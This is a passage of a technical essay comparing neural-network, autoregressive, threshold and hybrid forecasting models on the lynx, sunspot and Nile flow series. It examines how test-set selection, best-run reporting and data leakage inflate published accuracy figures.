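| NN(1, 2; 2) | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| NN(1, 2; 3) | 0.129 | 0.091 |
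| NN(1, 2, 3; 2) | 0.159 | 0.123 |
| NN(1, 2, 10; 2) | 0.138 | 0.118 |
| AR(2) | 0.134 | |
| Threshold model, SETAR(2; 6, 3) | 0.122 | |

The fair figure for the network is 0.114. The validation rule also favours NN(1, 2; 2) over the other networks, so a forecaster could have chosen it without seeing the test years. Choosing on the test years instead lowers its RMSE to 0.095, which cuts the MSE by about 30 per cent without making the method any better. (Kajitani and colleagues call 0.095 the lowest test error, but their table gives 0.091 for three hidden units.)

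Most of the other networks did badly. Of the eleven networks chosen by validation, only two beat the AR(2) and only one beat the threshold model. All four that lacked lag 2 had RMSEs of 0.24 or more, almost as bad as repeating last year's count. For NN(1, 2; 1), validation selected the version with a straight line in place of the curve, which makes it an AR(2). Its RMSE of 0.138 is close to the ordinary AR(2)'s 0.134.

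The winning network was trained on only 35 years of data, with the other 65 used for validation. The first two years can serve only as inputs, so it had 33 examples to estimate nine weights. It is impressive that it forecast the 1920s and 1930s at all well. But its total squared error over the 14 test years is 0.069 lower than the AR(2)'s, and Moran's equation loses 0.062 in 1929 alone.

### Could the lead be luck?

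Kajitani and colleagues checked the network's lead over the threshold model with Pitman's test, which compares the variances of two sets of errors for the same years. Call the two models' errors in a given year e₁ and e₂. The analyst calculates the sum e₁ + e₂ and the difference e₁ − e₂ for every year and then finds the correlation, r, between the sums and the differences. The covariance of the two is

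cov(e₁ + e₂, e₁ − e₂) = var(e₁) − var(e₂)

so if both models have errors of equal variance, the true correlation is zero. The test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of test years. The method assumes that errors in different years are independent, which is reasonable for one-step forecasts from a good model.

The result was t = 1.292, with a p-value of 0.22. If the two models were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 22 per cent of the time. (The paper prints r as 0.122, but that is the value of r². The correlation itself is about 0.35.)

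This doesn't show that the models are equally good, because 14 years are too few to detect anything but a very large difference. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, r must be at least 0.53. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.7, r reaches 0.53 only when one model's error variance is about 2.4 times the other's.

Kajitani and colleagues accept that the network's lead is not statistically significant, but they give two other arguments for the network. The first is that Tong's threshold model has two outliers among its 14 errors and the network has only one, which they take as a sign that the network found a pattern the threshold model missed. A difference of one year is weak evidence for that. The second is that the network took much less time to build than the threshold model. This is a real advantage, but an AR(2) is even quicker to build.

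Rech used a longer test period, the 44 years from 1891 to 1934, which includes the collapse of 1917 and 1918. He fitted his models to the first 70 years of the series. His network had one hidden unit and a direct linear link, with lags 1 and 3 as inputs. Before fitting the network, he tested whether a linear model was adequate for those 70 years and rejected linearity with a p-value of 0.0035.

Nevertheless, the network's forecasts were not statistically significantly better than those of a linear autoregression, either one or four years ahead. Teräsvirta's smooth-switching model had the lowest MSE, MAE and MAPE at both horizons and was significantly better than the network. The network came first only in the share of one-year forecasts that correctly predicted a large rise, a large fall or little change.

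So the nonlinearity is probably real, but a general-purpose network has trouble learning it from 70 values. Rech's estimated weights were so uncertain that none was clearly different from zero. The smooth-switching model has the right kind of nonlinearity built in, because Teräsvirta chose its form after decades of research on this very series. (That research used the later data too, which may have helped the model in Rech's test.)

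### Two errors for one AR(12)

In their book, Adhikari and Agrawal used the same 100 training years, 14 test years and base-10 logarithms as Kajitani and colleagues. They took two models from earlier work by G. Peter Zhang: an AR(12) and a network with seven lags, five hidden units and 46 weights. The AR(12) had an MSE of 0.0051, and the network had 0.0127.

Adhikari and Agrawal's paper on combining forecasts, from the same year, reports both models again. The AR(12) has a slightly lower MSE than the network (0.0128 against 0.0137) but a higher MAPE (3.28 against 2.91 per cent). The book gives the AR(12) a MAPE of 1.95 per cent.

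The next table puts these results beside the others for 1921 to 1934. All the errors are in base-10 logarithms.

| Forecast | Published in | MSE | MAPE of logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AR(12) | 2013 book | 0.0051 | 1.95% |
| Network, 7 lags and 5 hidden units | 2013 book | 0.0127 | 2.39% |
| AR(12) | 2013 paper | 0.0128 | 3.28% |
| NN(1, 2; 2), chosen by validation | 2005 paper | 0.0130 | |
| Network, 7 lags and 5 hidden units | 2013 paper | 0.0137 | 2.91% |
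| Threshold model | 2005 paper | 0.0149 | |
| Moran's AR(2), fitted to all years | | 0.0163 | 3.7% |
| ARIMA(12,0,9) | 2013 book | 0.0165 | 3.41% |
| AR(2) | 2005 paper | 0.0180 | |
| Support vector machine | 2013 book and paper | 0.0527 | 5.81% |
| Same count as last year | | 0.0687 | 7.8% |

Three sets of neural network results from two research teams give surprisingly similar MSEs, between 0.0127 and 0.0137, even though the networks have very different numbers of weights. The two results for the linear model are far apart, although it should be easier to reproduce because it has no random starting weights.

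The lower figure, an MSE of 0.0051, looks too good. It means that the 14 squared errors add up to 0.072, hardly more than the squared error of Moran's equation for 1929 alone. With the higher figure, the AR(12) and the networks are practically tied.

The paper's proposed method combines an ARIMA model, a neural network and a support vector machine. Its MSE on the lynx data is 0.0085, which is lower than that of any of the three alone but higher than that of the plain AR(12) in the book.

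### How one model's error can change several-fold

Moran's equation, with its weights held fixed, shows how much the error can depend on the setup.

| How Moran's equation is tested | MSE |
| --- | --- |
| One year ahead, 1921–1934 | 0.016 |
| One year ahead, 1917–1930 | 0.060 |
| All of 1921–1934 forecast from 1920 | 0.066 |
| One year ahead, 1921–1934, in natural logs | 0.087 |

Moving the 14-year test back by four years almost quadruples the MSE, because the test then includes the collapse of 1917. Forecasting the whole period from 1920 has a similar effect. The base of the logarithms does not affect the quality of the forecasts, but natural logarithms are 2.30 times as large as base-10 ones, so the MSE is 5.3 times as large. The MAPE of the logarithms stays the same, because the errors and the actual values grow by the same factor.

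Cadahía and Bravo (2021), in *Short-term prediction of Time Series based on bounding techniques*, tested several methods on the last 34 years instead of the last 14. Their better methods fit a 12-lag linear formula that gives extra weight to past periods resembling the present. The MAPE of these methods on the logarithms was about 5 per cent one year ahead, about 9 per cent two years ahead and 11 to 12 per cent three years ahead. The one-year error is much higher than either figure for the AR(12).

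A change of test years or units can't explain why the two AR(12) results differ, however. The support vector machine has exactly the same errors in the book and the paper, so both must use the same test years and logarithms. Adhikari and Agrawal's AR(9) for the sunspots also has nearly the same MSE in both, 483.6 and 483.5. They must have changed how they fitted the lynx AR(12) or how far ahead it forecast.

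According to the book, Adhikari and Agrawal repeated every experiment "a large number of times", except those with the support vector machine. Refitting an autoregression to the same data should give the same answer unless the settings change. If they varied the settings and reported the run with the best test result, 0.0051 would be too low for the same reason that 0.095 is too low for Kajitani and colleagues' network.

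### Forecasting the counts themselves

Gomes and Ludermir fitted their models to raw counts rather than logarithms. They used the first 102 years for fitting and tested on the last 12 years instead of the usual 14, so their test period runs from 1923 to 1934. Their networks have four lags, four hidden units and 25 or 26 weights. The table compares their results with some simpler forecasts for the same years.

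| Forecast for 1923–1934 | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of nine networks, average of 100 starts | 59,414 | 204 | 15% |
| DAN2 | 146,393 | 325 | 22% |
| Worst of nine networks, average of 100 starts | 175,619 | 324 | 23% |
| Moran's AR(2), one year ahead | 177,000 | 324 | 21% |
| Same count as last year | 758,000 | 765 | 52% |
| Average of 1,538 every year | 1,246,000 | 937 | 73% |
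| ARIMA(4,0,4) | 1,631,166 | 1,093 | 77% |
| AR(4) | 1,638,461 | 1,101 | 78% |

According to these figures, the best network is 27 times as accurate as an ARIMA model, but the ARIMA model is much worse than repeating last year's count and nine times as bad as Moran's equation. As with the accidental deaths, the linear models probably forecast the whole test period at once and the networks one step at a time. When Moran's equation forecasts all 12 years from 1922 at once, its MSE rises from 177,000 to about 1.4 million, which is close to the published ARIMA result.

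Using raw counts also changes which years contribute most to the error. In logarithms, 1929 contributes more to the squared error of Moran's equation than any other year. In counts it contributes only 2 per cent of the 12-year total, because the equation misses by 212 lynx that year, compared with 862 in 1933. Together, 1933 and 1934 make up two-thirds of the total. A comparison on raw counts therefore depends mostly on the peaks, while using logarithms gives the troughs much more influence.

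Scoring the counts by MSE also puts Moran's equation at a disadvantage, because its forecasts, converted back from logarithms, are roughly medians rather than means. The AR(2) had an RMSE of 0.238 in logarithms on the training years. If the errors in the logarithms are normally distributed with that standard deviation, the mean is 16 per cent above the median. Raising all 12 forecasts by 16 per cent reduces the MSE from 177,000 to about 80,000, lower than that of eight of the nine networks. The best network still has a lower MSE, 59,414, though here too Gomes and Ludermir may have used test years to decide when to stop training.

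## Sunspots, and the hybrid of ARIMA and a network

The yearly sunspot numbers allow a better test than the lynx counts, because researchers usually hold back 67 years for testing instead of 14. Published results conflict on whether a network or a linear autoregression forecasts the sunspots better. Most of the conflict comes from the autoregression, whose MSE on the same 67 years is 484 in one study and about 306 in two others. G. Peter Zhang also used the sunspots as one of three series to test the best-known compromise, a hybrid in which a network forecasts the errors of an ARIMA model.

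### The numbers and the cycle

Sunspots are dark patches on the sun. The Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf compiled the record in the nineteenth century. He counted ten for each group of spots and added the number of individual spots, so the "sunspot number" is an index rather than a count. The yearly values start in 1700. They peak about every eleven years, but the peaks range from 46 in 1816 to 190 in 1957.

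The sunspot number usually rises faster than it falls. It went from 4.4 in 1954 to 190.2 in 1957, then took seven years to drop to 10.2. Between 1921 and 1987 it rose in 24 of the years and fell in 43. Lynx numbers rise more slowly than they fall, and a linear autoregression has trouble reproducing the asymmetry in both series. This asymmetry is the main reason most analysts call the sunspot series nonlinear.

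In July 2015 the Royal Observatory of Belgium, which keeps the sunspot record, replaced the whole series. It dropped a factor of 0.6 that had kept later observations in line with Wolf's, and corrected several shifts in how observers had counted. The value for 1957 rose from 190 to 269. Where dropping the factor is the only change, the numbers rise by two-thirds and squared errors by a factor of 2.8, so an equally accurate forecast has a much larger MSE on the new series. All the sunspot errors below are on the old scale.

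### A network's win over a doubtful AR(9)

Adhikari and Agrawal fitted an AR(9) and a network with four lags, four hidden units and 25 weights to the sunspot data for 1700–1920, and forecast 1921–1987. In a separate paper, *A Homogeneous Ensemble of Artificial Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2011), they trained such a network with seven algorithms and averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to the algorithms that did well on 50 validation years.

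The table adds two simple forecasts. One repeats last year's number. The other uses the equation that Yule estimated in 1927 from the years 1749–1924, which is roughly

ŷₜ = 14 + 1.34yₜ₋₁ − 0.655yₜ₋₂

| Forecast for 1921–1987 | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of seven networks, best of 50 runs | 280 | | 31% |
| Network, 4 lags and 4 hidden units | 334 | 13.1 | 30% |
| Yule's equation, one year ahead | 410 | 15.1 | 39% |
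| AR(9) | 484 | 17.6 | 60% |
| Support vector machine | 793 | 18.3 | 40% |
| Same number as last year | 920 | 23.0 | 55% |

The network beats the AR(9) on all three measures, but the AR(9) is suspiciously poor. Yule's equation, with only two lags, also beats it on every measure. Büyükşahin and Ertekin (2018), in *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data using a new ARIMA-ANN hybrid*, used the same AR(9), network design and years, and got the opposite ranking, with an MSE of 307 for the AR(9) and 353 for the network. Zhang (2003) got almost identical results, 306 and 351. As with the lynx, the published errors agree quite well for the network but not for the linear model, and if 306 is right, the AR(9) beats the single network.

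The averaged networks' figure of 280 is lower than either, but it is too favourable because Adhikari and Agrawal ran each network 50 times from different starting weights and reported the lowest errors.

Even in a 67-year test, one bad forecast can substantially raise the MSE. In 1956 the sunspot number jumped from 38 to 142. Yule's equation forecasts 62 for that year, and this miss accounts for 23 per cent of its total squared error.

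### How quiet years dominate MAPE

The AR(9)'s MAPE is twice the network's, although its MAE is only a third higher. The two measures can differ this much because MAPE divides each error by the observed value, so errors count for more in years with few sunspots. An error of 10 in 1954, when the value was 4.4, is an error of 227 per cent and adds 3.4 percentage points to the MAPE over 67 years. The same error in 1957, when the value was 190.2, is 5 per cent and adds less than 0.1 points.

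If a model missed by 10 every year, the eleven years with values below 15 would produce just over half of its MAPE. MAPE therefore mostly measures how well a model forecasts the minima. This weighting is nearly the opposite of what a user concerned with solar storms needs, because storms are most common in active years. Repeating last year's number gives a lower MAPE than Adhikari and Agrawal's AR(9), 55 per cent against 60, but nearly twice the MSE.

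### A network built by statistical tests

Most researchers choose a network's size by trying several. Medeiros and Teräsvirta (2001), in *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks*, instead started from a linear autoregression and added a hidden unit only when a test found nonlinearity that the current model did not capture.

The usual theory of significance tests does not apply to this test, because if the extra unit contributes nothing, the weights inside it can take any value without changing the forecasts. Medeiros and Teräsvirta therefore replaced the candidate unit's S-shaped curve with a cubic approximation, which consists of squares, cubes and products of the lagged values. They then regressed the current model's errors on those terms, and added the unit if the terms explained more than chance would.

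They chose the lags similarly, before fitting any network. They fitted cubic polynomials in different subsets of the candidate lags and kept lags 1, 2 and 7, the subset with the best BIC. They then added lag 3 because the linear model's errors were correlated without it.

For the square roots of the sunspot numbers from 1700 to 1979, the test rejected the linear model (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁴) and a network with one hidden unit (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). The p-value for adding a third unit was 0.019, and the chosen network has two. The threshold gets stricter with each new unit, but the analyst still has to set its values. According to the paper, it is often reasonable to start at 10 per cent and halve the threshold each time. The threshold for the third unit would then be 2.5 per cent, and the unit would have been added.

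The two units are easy to interpret, which is rare for a network. One switches on at the start of each upswing and off before the peak, so it helps produce the fast rise. The other is on roughly when the sunspot number is above average, and helps give peaks and troughs their different shapes.

To forecast several years ahead, Medeiros and Teräsvirta ran the model forward 4,000 times with random errors and averaged the results. Simply feeding the network its own forecasts would give a biased forecast, because a curved function's output for an average input differs from its average output. The table shows the RMSE for 1980–2000, after the fitting period. Each of the two threshold models switches between linear formulas depending on past values.

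| Model | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network built by tests | 12.9 | 18.4 | 22.2 | 25.1 |
| Network with 9 lags and 10 hidden units | 15.0 | 20.7 | 27.3 | 39.6 |
| Linear autoregression | 18.9 | 26.5 | 27.8 | 26.7 |
| Chen's threshold model | 19.4 | 27.2 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| Tong's threshold model | 21.0 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 45.2 |

The small network's MSE for forecasts one year ahead is less than half the linear model's. This is better evidence for networks than Adhikari and Agrawal's result, because the linear model is not obviously faulty and a test on earlier data had already found strong nonlinearity. But the forecasts cover only about two cycles, and Medeiros and Teräsvirta did not test whether the differences were significant.

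The advantage shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. At eight years, the linear model is nearly as good by RMSE and slightly better by MAE, while the larger network is much worse than both. Sunspot numbers may be barely predictable that far ahead. *A hybrid prediction model of smoothed monthly mean sunspot number* estimates that the smoothed monthly numbers are predictable for at most 42 months, based on how quickly small differences in the series grow.

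### Zhang's hybrid

Zhang (2003), in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*, argued that a real series often contains both linear and nonlinear patterns, so an analyst should not have to choose between the two kinds of model. The hybrid treats each value as a sum, yₜ = Lₜ + Nₜ, of a linear part and a nonlinear part:

1. Fit an ARIMA model to the training data and calculate its one-step forecasts, L̂ₜ.
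2. Subtract them from the actual values to get the errors, eₜ = yₜ − L̂ₜ.
3. Train a network to forecast each error from earlier ones, N̂ₜ = f(eₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₂, …, eₜ₋ₙ).
4. Add the two forecasts, ŷₜ = L̂ₜ + N̂ₜ.

If the ARIMA model forecasts 100 and the network expects that forecast to be 8 too low, the hybrid forecasts 108.

Zhang compared the hybrid with an ARIMA model and a network, each used alone. For the sunspots, these were the AR(9) and the network with four lags and four hidden units. For the lynx, in base-10 logarithms, they were the AR(12) and the seven-lag network that Adhikari and Agrawal later reused. The third series was the weekly pound-dollar exchange rate from 1980 to 1993, in natural logarithms. Its ARIMA model was a random walk, which forecasts that next week's rate will equal this week's, and its network had seven lags and six hidden units. All forecasts were one step ahead.

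| Test | MSE: linear | MSE: network | MSE: hybrid | MAE: linear | MAE: network | MAE: hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunspots, 35 years | 217 | 205 | **187** | 11.3 | **10.2** | 10.8 |
| Sunspots, 67 years | 306 | 351 | **280** | 13.0 | 13.5 | **12.8** |
| Lynx, 14 years | 0.0205 | 0.0205 | **0.0172** | 0.112 | 0.112 | **0.104** |
| Pound–dollar, 1 month | 3.68 | 2.76 | **2.67** | 502 | 422 | **415** |
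| Pound–dollar, 6 months | 5.657 | 5.711 | **5.655** | 604 | 595 | **588** |
| Pound–dollar, 12 months | 4.53 | 4.53 | **4.36** | 536 | 525 | **512** |

(The exchange-rate errors are in units of 10⁻⁵.)

The hybrid has the lowest MSE in every row. Of the two single models, the network has the lower MSE on sunspots over the 35 years to 1955, but the AR(9) has the lower MSE over all 67 years. Subtracting the shorter test from the longer one gives MSEs for 1956–1987 of about 404 for the AR(9), 511 for the network and 382 for the hybrid. Those years include the highest peak on record. The values for 1957, 1958 and 1959 are all above 154, the highest in the training data, so the network had to forecast from values outside the range it was trained on.

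The hybrid's six wins are less impressive than they look. Over 67 years of sunspots, its total squared error is about 1,740 below the AR(9)'s, and a single miss of 42 adds about that much. On the lynx data, its MSE is 16 per cent lower than those of its two rivals. But Kajitani and colleagues tested an AR(2) on the same years and got 0.0180, almost as good as the hybrid's MSE, and their small network's 0.0130 was better than the hybrid's. On the exchange rate, the hybrid improves on the random walk by 4 per cent over a year and by almost nothing over six months. Its larger gain over one month is based on about four forecasts.

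### Do the two parts add up?

In one sense the hybrid's central assumption always holds, because any series is the sum of a linear forecast and that forecast's error. The useful question is whether a network can forecast the error from earlier errors alone.

ARIMA errors can certainly contain something predictable. As Pereira, Scarpin and Teixeira Júnior (2016), in *Time Series Forecasting by Using a Neural ARIMA Model*, point out, a good ARIMA model leaves errors that are uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. Suppose the errors follow

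eₜ = uₜ + 0.5uₜ₋₁uₜ₋₂

where the u's are independent random shocks with an average of zero. The correlation between eₜ and every earlier error is zero, so a linear model finds nothing. But if the last two shocks were both large and positive, the next error will probably be positive too, and a network might learn this.

The method can work poorly if the nonlinear part depends on the level of the series. Suppose the true relationship is multiplicative, and in some phase of the cycle the actual value is always 10 per cent above the linear forecast. The error is then 1 when the forecast is 10 and 15 when the forecast is 150. A network that receives only past errors has no direct information about the current level, so it can't determine the right correction. This is a practical concern for the sunspot series, because both hidden units in Medeiros and Teräsvirta's network respond to its past levels.

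The order of fitting also matters. The linear ARIMA model is fitted to the whole series first, so it absorbs some of the nonlinear pattern and distorts the rest. *A Hybrid Forecasting Structure Based On Arima And Artificial Neural Network Models* (2024) argues that the remainder is probably a mixture of linear and nonlinear errors, so an analyst can't assume it is purely nonlinear.

Adding a network to ARIMA can hardly worsen the fit to the training data, because the network can always forecast an error of zero. It can still worsen the forecasts on new data if it has overfitted noise in ARIMA's errors.

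### When the hybrid loses to its parts

Taskaya-Temizel and Casey, in *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, found this problem. They used nine monthly US series, including retail sales and industrial production, and held back the last 12 months of each. For each series they tried 256 network designs, trained each from 30 random starts, and compared the average errors of forecasts one month ahead. The hybrid combined an autoregression with a network fitted to the autoregression's errors.

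By their count, a single model beat the hybrid on five of the nine series, though only slightly on two of them. The hybrid beat the plain autoregression on six, but on four of those it reduced RMSE by about 2 per cent or less. On total retail sales, its RMSE was 32 per cent higher than the autoregression's (727 against 552). A plot of the errors showed that making no correction would have been better than using the network's corrections.

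The same experiment shows how much better results can look when a researcher reports only the best run. The networks beat the autoregression on two of the nine series on average over 30 starts, but on eight when only the best of the 30 is counted.

### Later hybrids and their claims

Researchers have proposed many fixes for the hybrid's weaknesses. Mehdi Khashei and Mehdi Bijari gave the network the original data and the ARIMA forecast as well as the past errors, and trained it to combine them. This removes the assumption that the linear and nonlinear parts add together. C. Narendra Babu and B. Eswara Reddy used a moving average to split the series into a smooth and a volatile part before fitting either model. Büyükşahin and Ertekin combined the two ideas by forecasting a moving average with an ARIMA model, then giving that forecast to a network along with recent values and their deviations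 from the moving average.

They tested all of these on Zhang's three series, with the same training and test periods, and averaged the results of each network-based method over 50 runs. They then repeated the tests using empirical mode decomposition (EMD), which breaks each series into simpler waves. They forecast each wave separately and added up the forecasts.

| Method | Sunspot MSE | Sunspot MSE with EMD | Pound–dollar MSE (×10⁻⁵) | Pound–dollar MSE with EMD (×10⁻⁵) |
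| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 353 | 120 | 3.47 | 0.56 |
| Linear model | 307 | 99 | 3.53 | 0.36 |
| Zhang's hybrid | 289 | 90 | 3.45 | 0.35 |
| Babu and Reddy's hybrid | 240 | 101 | 3.51 | 0.36 |
| Khashei and Bijari's hybrid | 205 | 99 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Büyükşahin and Ertekin's hybrid | 194 | 88 | 2.95 | 0.33 |

Without EMD, Zhang's hybrid improves on the AR(9) by only 6 per cent on sunspots, while the two hybrids in which the network also receives the original data improve on it by a third or more. This substantial gain fits the objection that the correction depends on the level of the series, but it may also come from the use of older data. The plain network has four lags, and the AR(9) has nine. An ARIMA forecast or deviations from a 15-year moving average give a network information from further back in the cycle. The comparison does not include a plain network with nine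 or more lags, which would be a fairer test.

The results with EMD are too good to believe. Exchange rates are very hard to forecast, yet EMD appears to remove nine-tenths of the random walk's squared error. The likely reason is that EMD draws smooth curves through the peaks and troughs of a series, so the wave it assigns to one week depends on later peaks and troughs. Büyükşahin and Ertekin describe decomposing the original series as a first step, before any forecasting. If that series included the test period, every model received information about the future. A valid test would repeat the decomposition for each forecast, using only the data available at the time.

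Khashei and Mahdavi Sharif (2021), in *A Kalman filter-based hybridization model of statistical and intelligent approaches*, acknowledge that the traditional hybrid can perform worse than its components. They say that their own version, which they tested on exchange rates, is guaranteed not to. No method can guarantee this for future data, so the guarantee can apply at most to the data used for fitting.

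### Networks with ARMA errors

In *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, Jensen and Koopman (2026) reverse the roles in Zhang's hybrid. Their network describes how the series depends on other variables, and an ARMA model (ARIMA without differencing) describes the remaining errors. They estimate both parts together, which avoids the distortion from fitting one part first.

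The simplest case has errors that follow an AR(1):

yₜ = f(xₜ) + uₜ, where uₜ = φuₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here f is the network and xₜ stands for the other variables. Subtracting φ times the previous period's equation gives

yₜ − φyₜ₋₁ = f(xₜ) − φf(xₜ₋₁) + εₜ

and the remaining errors, εₜ, are uncorrelated. For any trial value of φ, the program can therefore train the network by ordinary least squares on the transformed equation. An outer search looks for the φ that gives the smallest sum of squares. The full method does the same with more general ARMA errors. This supplies the moving-average terms that an ordinary feed-forward network lacks.

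In simulations with 250 to 5,000 observations, the model usually forecast better than networks with lagged inputs when the errors followed an ARMA process. When the data came from a process with lagged inputs, a network with the correct lags was usually only slightly better, although its advantage grew with more data and less noise.

Jensen and Koopman also predicted daily cloud cover at 861 places in and around the Mediterranean from temperature, pressure and two measures of humidity. They had 5,370 days of data for each place and tested their model on 2016–2018. It was significantly more accurate than a linear regression in most places, with or without the previous day's cloud cover as an input. Against a linear regression with ARMA errors, its clearest gains were in the mountains, where air repeatedly crosses the threshold at which clouds form. When an LSTM, a network with a built-in memory,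 received the previous day's cloud cover, it was about as accurate as their model over most of mainland Europe but less accurate over much of the sea and North Africa.

These predictions use the same day's weather, which the models treat as known, but a sunspot forecaster has no such information about next year. With no other variables, f(xₜ) is a constant and the model reduces to an ordinary ARMA model. To make it nonlinear for sunspots, the analyst would have to put past sunspot numbers into xₜ, and would then have about 220 yearly observations for training instead of several thousand daily ones.

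## The Nile: a series with little left to predict

Most of the pattern in the annual flow of the Nile at Aswan comes from one event, a drop of more than a fifth around 1898. Since then the flow has varied almost randomly around a fixed average, and forecasting that average every year is about as accurate as using a good linear model. Gomes and Ludermir report a network whose MSE for 1959–1970 is 29 per cent lower still. The improvement is hard to explain by luck alone, but the test years may have influenced the network's training.

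### One hundred flows and one drop

R Documentation's *Flow of the River Nile* gives the flow in units of 100 million cubic metres, so the first value, 1,120 for 1871, is 112 cubic kilometres of water. Palate's *Modeling Nile riverflow* lists all 100 values, which average 919 and range from 456 in 1913 to 1,370 in 1879.

The flow averaged 1,098 from 1871 to 1898 and 850 from 1899 to 1970. It fell below 900 in only two of the 28 years before the drop and exceeded the old average in only three of the 72 years after it. Cobb used the series in 1978 to study how to date such a change, and Balke used it in 1993 in a paper on detecting shifts in level. In *dlm*, a guide to a statistical package, Petris (2009) links the drop to the construction of a dam at Aswan. But engineers did not finish that dam until 1902, so it does not easily explain the low flows of 1899 to 1901.

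The drop also makes each year's flow appear to depend more on the previous year's than it does. Over all 100 years, the correlation between one year's flow and the next is 0.50, but much of that arises because neighbouring years are nearly always on the same side of the drop. From 1899 onwards the correlation is only 0.18. Chance alone would often produce a correlation that large in 72 independent values, and even if the true correlation were 0.18, a linear forecast from the previous year's flow would remove only 3 per cent of the squared error.

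### The local level model

Statisticians often use the Nile to introduce the local level model, which treats each flow as a slowly moving average plus noise. Commandeur, Koopman and Ooms (2011), in *Statistical Software for State Space Methods*, write it as two equations:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ

Here μₜ is the unobserved level, εₜ is the noise in one year's flow, and ηₜ is the change in the level. A wet year raises εₜ but does not affect later years, while a lasting change in climate would appear in ηₜ.

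The model looks different from an ARIMA model, but it produces the same forecasts as ARIMA(0,1,1). Differencing the flows gives

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ηₜ₋₁ + εₜ − εₜ₋₁

Neighbouring changes share one noise term with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ²_ε. Changes two or more years apart share no noise terms, so they are uncorrelated. A moving average with one term, uₜ + θuₜ₋₁, has the same pattern, so for a suitable θ the two models are equivalent.

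The step from there to exponential smoothing is short. In ARIMA(0,1,1) the forecast for next year is yₜ + θuₜ, where uₜ is this year's forecast error. Since yₜ is this year's forecast plus uₜ,

ŷₜ₊₁ = ŷₜ + (1 + θ)uₜ

Each new forecast is the old forecast plus a fixed fraction of the latest error. This method, called exponential smoothing, predates Box and Jenkins's book.

### How large the errors have to be

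The usual variance estimates for the Nile are 15,099 for the noise and 1,469 for the yearly change in the level. They determine the best fraction to use. Let P be the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about the level just before a new flow arrives. The best weight for the new error is

k = P / (P + σ²_ε)

because P + σ²_ε is the variance of the forecast error and P is the part of it that comes from the level. After the correction, the uncertainty falls to (1 − k)P, and the next change in the level adds σ²_η. Once the process has settled down, these two effects cancel:

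P = (1 − k)P + σ²_η

The solution is P = 5,501, which makes k = 0.267 and θ = −0.733. The latest flow therefore gets a weight of 27 per cent, the one before it 20 per cent, the next 14 per cent, and so on.

The forecast error has a variance of 5,501 + 15,099 = 20,600, so its standard deviation is 143.5. Applying the rule to the actual flows for every year from 1872 to 1970, starting from the 1871 flow, also gives an RMSE of 143.5.

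If the model is right and its random terms are normally distributed, no forecast based on past flows, whether from a linear method or a neural network, can have a lower expected squared error than the model's own. A typical error would be about 16 per cent of the average flow. Even a forecast made knowing the true level each year would have an RMSE of 123.

The variance estimates are uncertain. *State Space Methods in Ox/SsfPack* (Pelagatti, 2011) reports a standard error of 1,271 for the level variance, nearly as large as the estimate. Lowering the level variance by one standard error changes the best weight from 0.27 to 0.11, and raising it by the same amount changes the weight to 0.34. *Stochastic level model*, a section of an online course text, treats the starting level differently and gets a noise variance of 15,337 and a level variance of 1,218, which lowers the weight to 0.24 but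 leaves the typical error at 143.

### Allowing for the break

Pelagatti then adds a single break to the model. The estimated variance of the level falls practically to zero, so the model no longer needs a moving level at all. It has one fixed level before the break and another after it, with a noise variance of 16,136. This version makes the observed flows about 26,000 times as likely as the version without a break, at the cost of one extra parameter and a date chosen after looking at the data. Petris reaches the same conclusion with a jump in 1899. (Pelagatti dates the break to 1897, but the estimated drop of 247.78 is exactly the difference between the averages for 1871–1898 and 1899–1970.)

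In this version, the best forecast is the average flow since the break, and the typical error is about 127 instead of 144. The slowly moving level mostly served to fit one sudden change.

### Twelve test years

Gomes and Ludermir trained their models on the flows up to 1958 and tested them on the flows from 1959 to 1970. A forecaster in 1958 who knew about the break could have averaged the 60 flows since 1899 and forecast 844 for each of the next twelve years. The table compares that forecast and other simple ones with the published results.

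| Forecast for 1959–1970 | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of nine networks, average of 100 starts | 13,341 | 100 | 11.8% |
| DAN2 | 14,601 | 104 | 12.1% |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.267 | 18,008 | 110 | 12.9% |
| Average of 1899–1958 (844) | 18,791 | 115 | 12.8% |
| Worst of nine networks, average of 100 starts | 19,759 | 118 | 13.5% |
| Average of 1871–1958 (925) | 19,869 | 112 | 13.6% |
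| AR(4) | 21,880 | 118 | 13.8% |
| ARIMA(3,0,2) | 25,948 | 129 | 13.6% |
| Same flow as last year | 26,738 | 136 | 15.2% |

(For the best network, Gomes and Ludermir print an MSE of 13,062, but their sum of squared errors divided by 12 gives 13,341.)

The simple forecasts perform roughly as the theory predicts. The year 1964, when the flow reached 1,170, accounts for 47 per cent of the constant forecast's squared error. Averaging all 88 training years despite the break harms accuracy surprisingly little, and even gives a lower MAE, because the test years happened to average 878, about midway between the two constants.

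The forecast horizon, which may explain much of the disagreement on the deaths and lynx series, has little effect on the error for the Nile. Exponential smoothing estimates the level at 894 at the end of 1958. Forecasting 894 for all twelve years gives an MSE of 17,932, practically the same as updating the forecast every year.

### The missing 90 units in the ARIMA forecasts

The published ARIMA model is much less accurate than a constant forecast, so a longer horizon can't explain its errors. They look like those of a forecast that was far too low. A constant forecast of 787 would have an MSE of 25,941, an MAE of 129 and a MAPE of 13.7 per cent, almost exactly the published figures.

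The reason may be that the forecasts started from the wrong date. As on the deaths series, Gomes and Ludermir appear to have fitted the ARIMA model to the test years as well. If their software then forecast the next twelve values, the forecasts would be for 1971–1982. The last three flows in the series are 718, 714 and 740, and exponential smoothing gives a level of 798 at the end of 1970. Comparing such forecasts with the flows of 1959–1970 would give errors much like those in the table.

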